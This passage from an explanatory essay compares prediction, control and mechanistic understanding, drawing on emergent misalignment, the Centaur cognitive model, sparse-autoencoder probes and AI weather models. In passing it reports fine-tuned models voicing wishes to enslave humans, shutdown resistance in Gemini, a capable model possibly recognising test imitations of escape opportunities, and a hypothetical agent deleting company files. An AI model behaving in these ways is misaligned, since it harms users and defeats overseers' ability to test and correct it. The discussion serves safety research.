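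Calling the feature a "persona" also implies that the bad answers belong together because a certain kind of character would give them. The feature might instead make harmful text of every sort more likely, with no character involved. A character has harmless traits too, such as a manner of speaking or a taste in jokes. If strengthening the feature brought out a consistent set of these, "persona" would be a better label than "harmful text". OpenAI's search also found features for sarcasm and satire that contributed to misalignment, so several characters may be involved, or a mixture that doesn't amount to one.

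Betley and colleagues' control with the security class favours the persona account, because the code was the same and only its apparent motive differed. It isn't decisive, since a request that mentions a class also resembles ordinary, harmless text. A network that merely associated such text with harmless answers might not have shown the effect either.

The persona feature helps explain why the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer rather than an ordinary one, but not why training on code strengthened the feature instead of only teaching the model to write bad code. In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues trained models to misbehave only on the subject of their training examples. They found that general misalignment fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model than narrow misalignment did. This helps explain why misalignment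 spreads beyond that subject, whatever the feature should be called.

It is unclear whether the fine-tuned model believes what it says about enslaving humans or is only playing a role. Von Klinski and colleagues' distinction suggests an experiment using factual questions. If a probe for the original assistant's beliefs still marked the model's false answers as false, the model would probably be playing a role and have kept its old beliefs. If the probe marked them as true, the beliefs might have changed, or fine-tuning might have moved the truth direction so that the probe no longer worked. Cooney's results make such a move a serious possibility, so researchers would first have to check the probe on facts that the fine-tuned model still answers correctly.

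## Whether prediction and control are enough

Researchers can use persona directions to predict and reduce a model's misbehaviour without knowing whether it is playing a character or has changed its beliefs. A developer who only wants a well-behaved model may not care which is true.

We can predict a system if we can tell in advance what it will do, and control it if we can change what it does. We understand it, in the sense that matters here, if we know how it produces its behaviour. We can often do one of these without the others. We can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but we can't prevent the storm by holding the needle still. Surgeons in the 1840s made patients unconscious with ether without knowing how it worked.

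### Tides and falling leaves

Cummins uses the tides to show that people can predict something without understanding it. Sailors relied on tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides by the moon's gravity, and Cummins says that the explanation did not improve the predictions. Conversely, physics explains why a falling leaf swirls, but predicting its path would be hopeless. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denied that physics explains the leaf's path, but Cummins replies that her argument shows only that we can't predict it.

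He overstates the case of the tides. Since the nineteenth century, people have calculated tide tables by adding together cycles whose lengths come from the motions of the moon and sun. They still have to measure the size of each cycle at the port, but they know from astronomy which cycles to look for.

A tide table also works only while the port stays the same. If engineers build a barrier across the bay, the old records no longer apply, and predicting the tides requires working out how water will flow around it. Even when past behaviour is an excellent guide to an undisturbed system, it can be a poor guide to that system after an intervention.

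### Putting prediction first

In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue that the best explanation of behaviour often does not predict it best, although psychologists have usually assumed that it does. They also argue that many research programmes would achieve more by aiming at prediction first.

Their main worry is *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidents of the sample as if they were real patterns. In one of their calculations, researchers fit a formula to data from 50 people, using 20 measurements that are each only weakly related to the outcome they want to predict. On average, the formula appears to account for 45 per cent of the variation in that sample but accounts for only 2 per cent in new people. They see *p-hacking*, trying several analyses and reporting whichever gives the best result, as overfitting by the researcher instead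 of the formula.

Overfitting can make a true model predict worse than a false one. Suppose an outcome depends on 20 factors and a researcher has data on 50 people. A model with all 20 factors has the right form, but 50 people are too few to estimate the strength of each factor accurately. A model with only the three strongest factors leaves out 17 of the causes, yet it may predict better for new people.

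Yarkoni and Westfall therefore want psychologists to test their models on data not used to fit them. They expect this to produce better explanations in the long run, though they accept that some behaviour may be too complicated for any theory people can understand. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns against treating a model built for prediction as an explanation, because such models are often deliberately unrealistic. The success of the three-factor model, for example, would not show that the other 17 factors have no effect.

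### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to predict human behaviour this way is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, into plain text. They then fine-tuned Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

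They trained on 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest. If p is the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made, its score is

score = −(average of ln p)

A lower score is better, and e^(−score) turns it back into a typical probability for the person's actual choice.

| | Score | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
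| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did well on experiments outside its training data. In one, people chose among three options, and Centaur typically assigned a probability of 66 per cent to the option they chose. The cognitive model typically assigned it 38 per cent, barely better than guessing, but its designers had not built it to transfer to new tasks.

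Critics have asked what Centaur uses to make these predictions. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. It might have worked out the task from the remaining text, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the text in three ways:

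- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and chose.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks after either of the first two changes, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. In every case it did significantly better with the original text.

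Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices, and doesn't truly understand the instructions. Centaur's failure to follow the instruction to choose J is weak evidence for this. Centaur had to predict a person's next choice, and the record showed that the person wasn't choosing J every time, so a good predictor would have ignored the instruction too. The results from the choices alone are more damaging, because if a model can beat a cognitive model without information about the options, beating the cognitive model is poor evidence that it has captured how people weigh those options.

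Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that other language models came close to Centaur on one planning game after simply being told how the game was structured. They compare Centaur to an aeroplane, which flies without working like a bird. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

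Centaur also lacks some human limits. According to *Science* (2025), critics complain that it can recall more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. Bowers and colleagues add in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it is unclear what psychologists would have learned even if Centaur had behaved like a person in such tests.

### Using a predictor to find an explanation

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz and colleagues, who created Centaur, did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's results. But in their original paper, they anticipate the objection that Centaur explains nothing. They call the model a step towards a theory and show how it could help psychologists find one.

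In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Given the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model and measured its fit with the *Akaike information criterion*, which penalises bad predictions and extra adjustable numbers, so lower scores are better. The tie-breaking rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

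The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, and a more reliable expert had rated that product positively. The researchers therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the number of positive ratings and the reliability of the experts. This model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and a person can read it.

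This example is a good answer to the objection that Centaur is useless for explanation. The researchers used Centaur to find where their rule failed, and other psychologists can test the revised rule without Centaur. A new experiment would be a stronger test, because the researchers revised the rule by studying choices it had failed to predict. The example does not show that Centaur weighs the ratings as people do.

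Centaur can also be useful without explaining anything. Binz and colleagues suggest testing experiments on it before recruiting people. Musslick (2025) compares simulators of this kind to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers who want to learn about the mind from the model itself compare versions with different designs or training, or with parts removed, to find out which features a model needs to behave as people do.

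### Prediction with a plausible story

Language models can also give reasons for the choices they predict. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining the decision. A model can do the first two without identifying what led the person to that decision. Nisbett and Wilson's students also gave plausible reasons for saying "Tide" but left out the word pairs.

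Wang would accept a language model's explanation if it met four conditions. Researchers should say exactly what the explanation is about, such as sensitivity to losses or attention to certain information. The evidence should suit that claim; for example, eye movements might support a claim about attention. A system that merely invents good reasons should fail the test. The researchers should claim no more than they tested.

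Suppose a model says that someone refused a coin toss, which would have won them £11 or lost them £10, because they hate losing. They might instead dislike uncertainty. To find out, a researcher could offer them a choice between £10 for certain and a toss for £21 or nothing. The gap between the two outcomes of the toss is still £21, but the person can no longer lose money. If they count losses double, the two tosses are worth

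0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −4.5

0.5 × 21 = 10.5

They should therefore refuse the original toss but prefer the new one to a certain £10. Someone who strongly dislikes uncertainty should refuse both. A model could get this general pattern from a textbook, so predicting which people would change their answer would be more impressive.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers have similarly argued about whether to aim for useful results or full explanations. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features, help detect harmful requests. For comparison, they trained a simple probe directly on the activations. They also tested both methods on kinds of request missing from the training examples.

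The simple probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the simple probe on the new kinds of request. A probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the copy had lost information about harm.

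The team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now wanted to pick problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems, and try simple methods first. Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance is a good example, because rewording Gemini's instructions answered the main question without anyone examining the model's activations.

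The comparison on harmful requests is strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect such requests. It is weaker evidence against autoencoders in general, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. A probe can't be trained to find a concept that nobody has thought of. Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) distinguish between these known and unknown concepts in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

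### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that an explanation short enough for a person to understand will leave out too much of what their many interacting parts do. They also think mechanistic interpretability has produced too little after years of effort. They would rather work from the top down: find patterns across many activations that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, and use them to monitor and control the model.

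Some results support their pessimism. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They found attention heads that did this and worked out roughly what information the heads used. But when they replaced the usual letters with random ones, their account explained only part of what the heads did.

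The weather is an awkward example for Hendrycks and Hiscott, because traditional forecasters use equations for how air moves, warms and carries water, even though they don't track every molecule. Their success is a reason to describe a complex system in larger parts, not to stop looking for mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own approach also involves changing a network's internals to see what happens, so much of the disagreement is about how large the parts of an explanation should be.

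### Conditions nobody has tested

Newer weather models learn from records of past weather instead of using physical equations. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how well such a model forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained a model called FourCastNet after removing all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 from its data, and it could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Physical equations have an advantage here because the same laws govern weak and strong storms, although the approximations that forecasters add may not hold for both.

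An invented example shows why good predictions on familiar inputs can't remove this problem. Suppose a network repeats lists of digits, and its developers have tested it only on lists of up to six digits. Ana studies the results and finds that the network gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, so she predicts that it will repeat a list of n digits perfectly with probability 0.99ⁿ. Ben looks inside and finds that the network copies each digit into one of seven slots, with a 1 per cent error rate. Once the slots are full, it guesses any further digits, with a 1 in 10 chance of getting each right.

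| Digits in the list | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97% |
| 6 | 94% | 94% |
| 8 | 92% | 9% |
| 12 | 89% | Almost 0% |

No number of tests on short lists could show whether Ana or Ben is right, because they predict the same results. Testing a few lists of eight digits would show which of them is right, and Ben's claim about slots gives the developers a reason to try it. That test is easy to run, but it is much harder to test how a model would behave if it had a real opportunity to escape human control, because developers can't safely offer it one and a capable model might recognise an imitation.

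Ben could also be wrong, because the network might have a backup store that it uses only when the slots are full, just as some heads in GPT-2 take over only when others stop working. His findings on short lists support a prediction about longer ones but don't guarantee it. Interpretable methods also don't always work better on new inputs. Google DeepMind's simple probe did better than the autoencoder features on new kinds of harmful request, although these were still kinds that the researchers had thought to collect.

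### What each purpose requires

A developer debugging a model needs to know what to change and whether the change will cause trouble elsewhere. Experiments on behaviour are often enough, as they were with the ambiguous instructions given to Gemini. Understanding the mechanism matters more when a fault keeps coming back in new forms, because each repair may have fixed only the cases the developer tested.

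How much overseers need to know about a model's workings depends on the task. A probe that flags suspicious requests for a person to check needs to be accurate on the requests users send, and its operators can measure that without knowing how the model works. Approving a model for situations that nobody can test in advance is harder, because good behaviour in other tests is weak evidence by itself. Overseers also need evidence about what produces the behaviour and whether the same process will operate in the new situation. If they can't get it, they can restrict the model to conditions like those already tested, or add safeguards that work even if it misbehaves.

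In science, the explanation is usually the goal. Psychologists who want to know how people choose between products can use Centaur to find weaknesses in a theory, but they still need the theory. The theory doesn't have to describe neurons if the question is which ratings people use and how they combine them.

*Assigning responsibility* requires knowing whose decisions made a difference and what those people could have foreseen. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's files. Investigators could rerun the task in a copy of the system, once with the user's instructions reworded and once with a safeguard restored that the developer had removed. If only the safeguard prevents the deletion, that points to the developer's decision to remove it. A map of the agent's circuits would add little, unless it showed that the developer could have discovered the danger beforehand.
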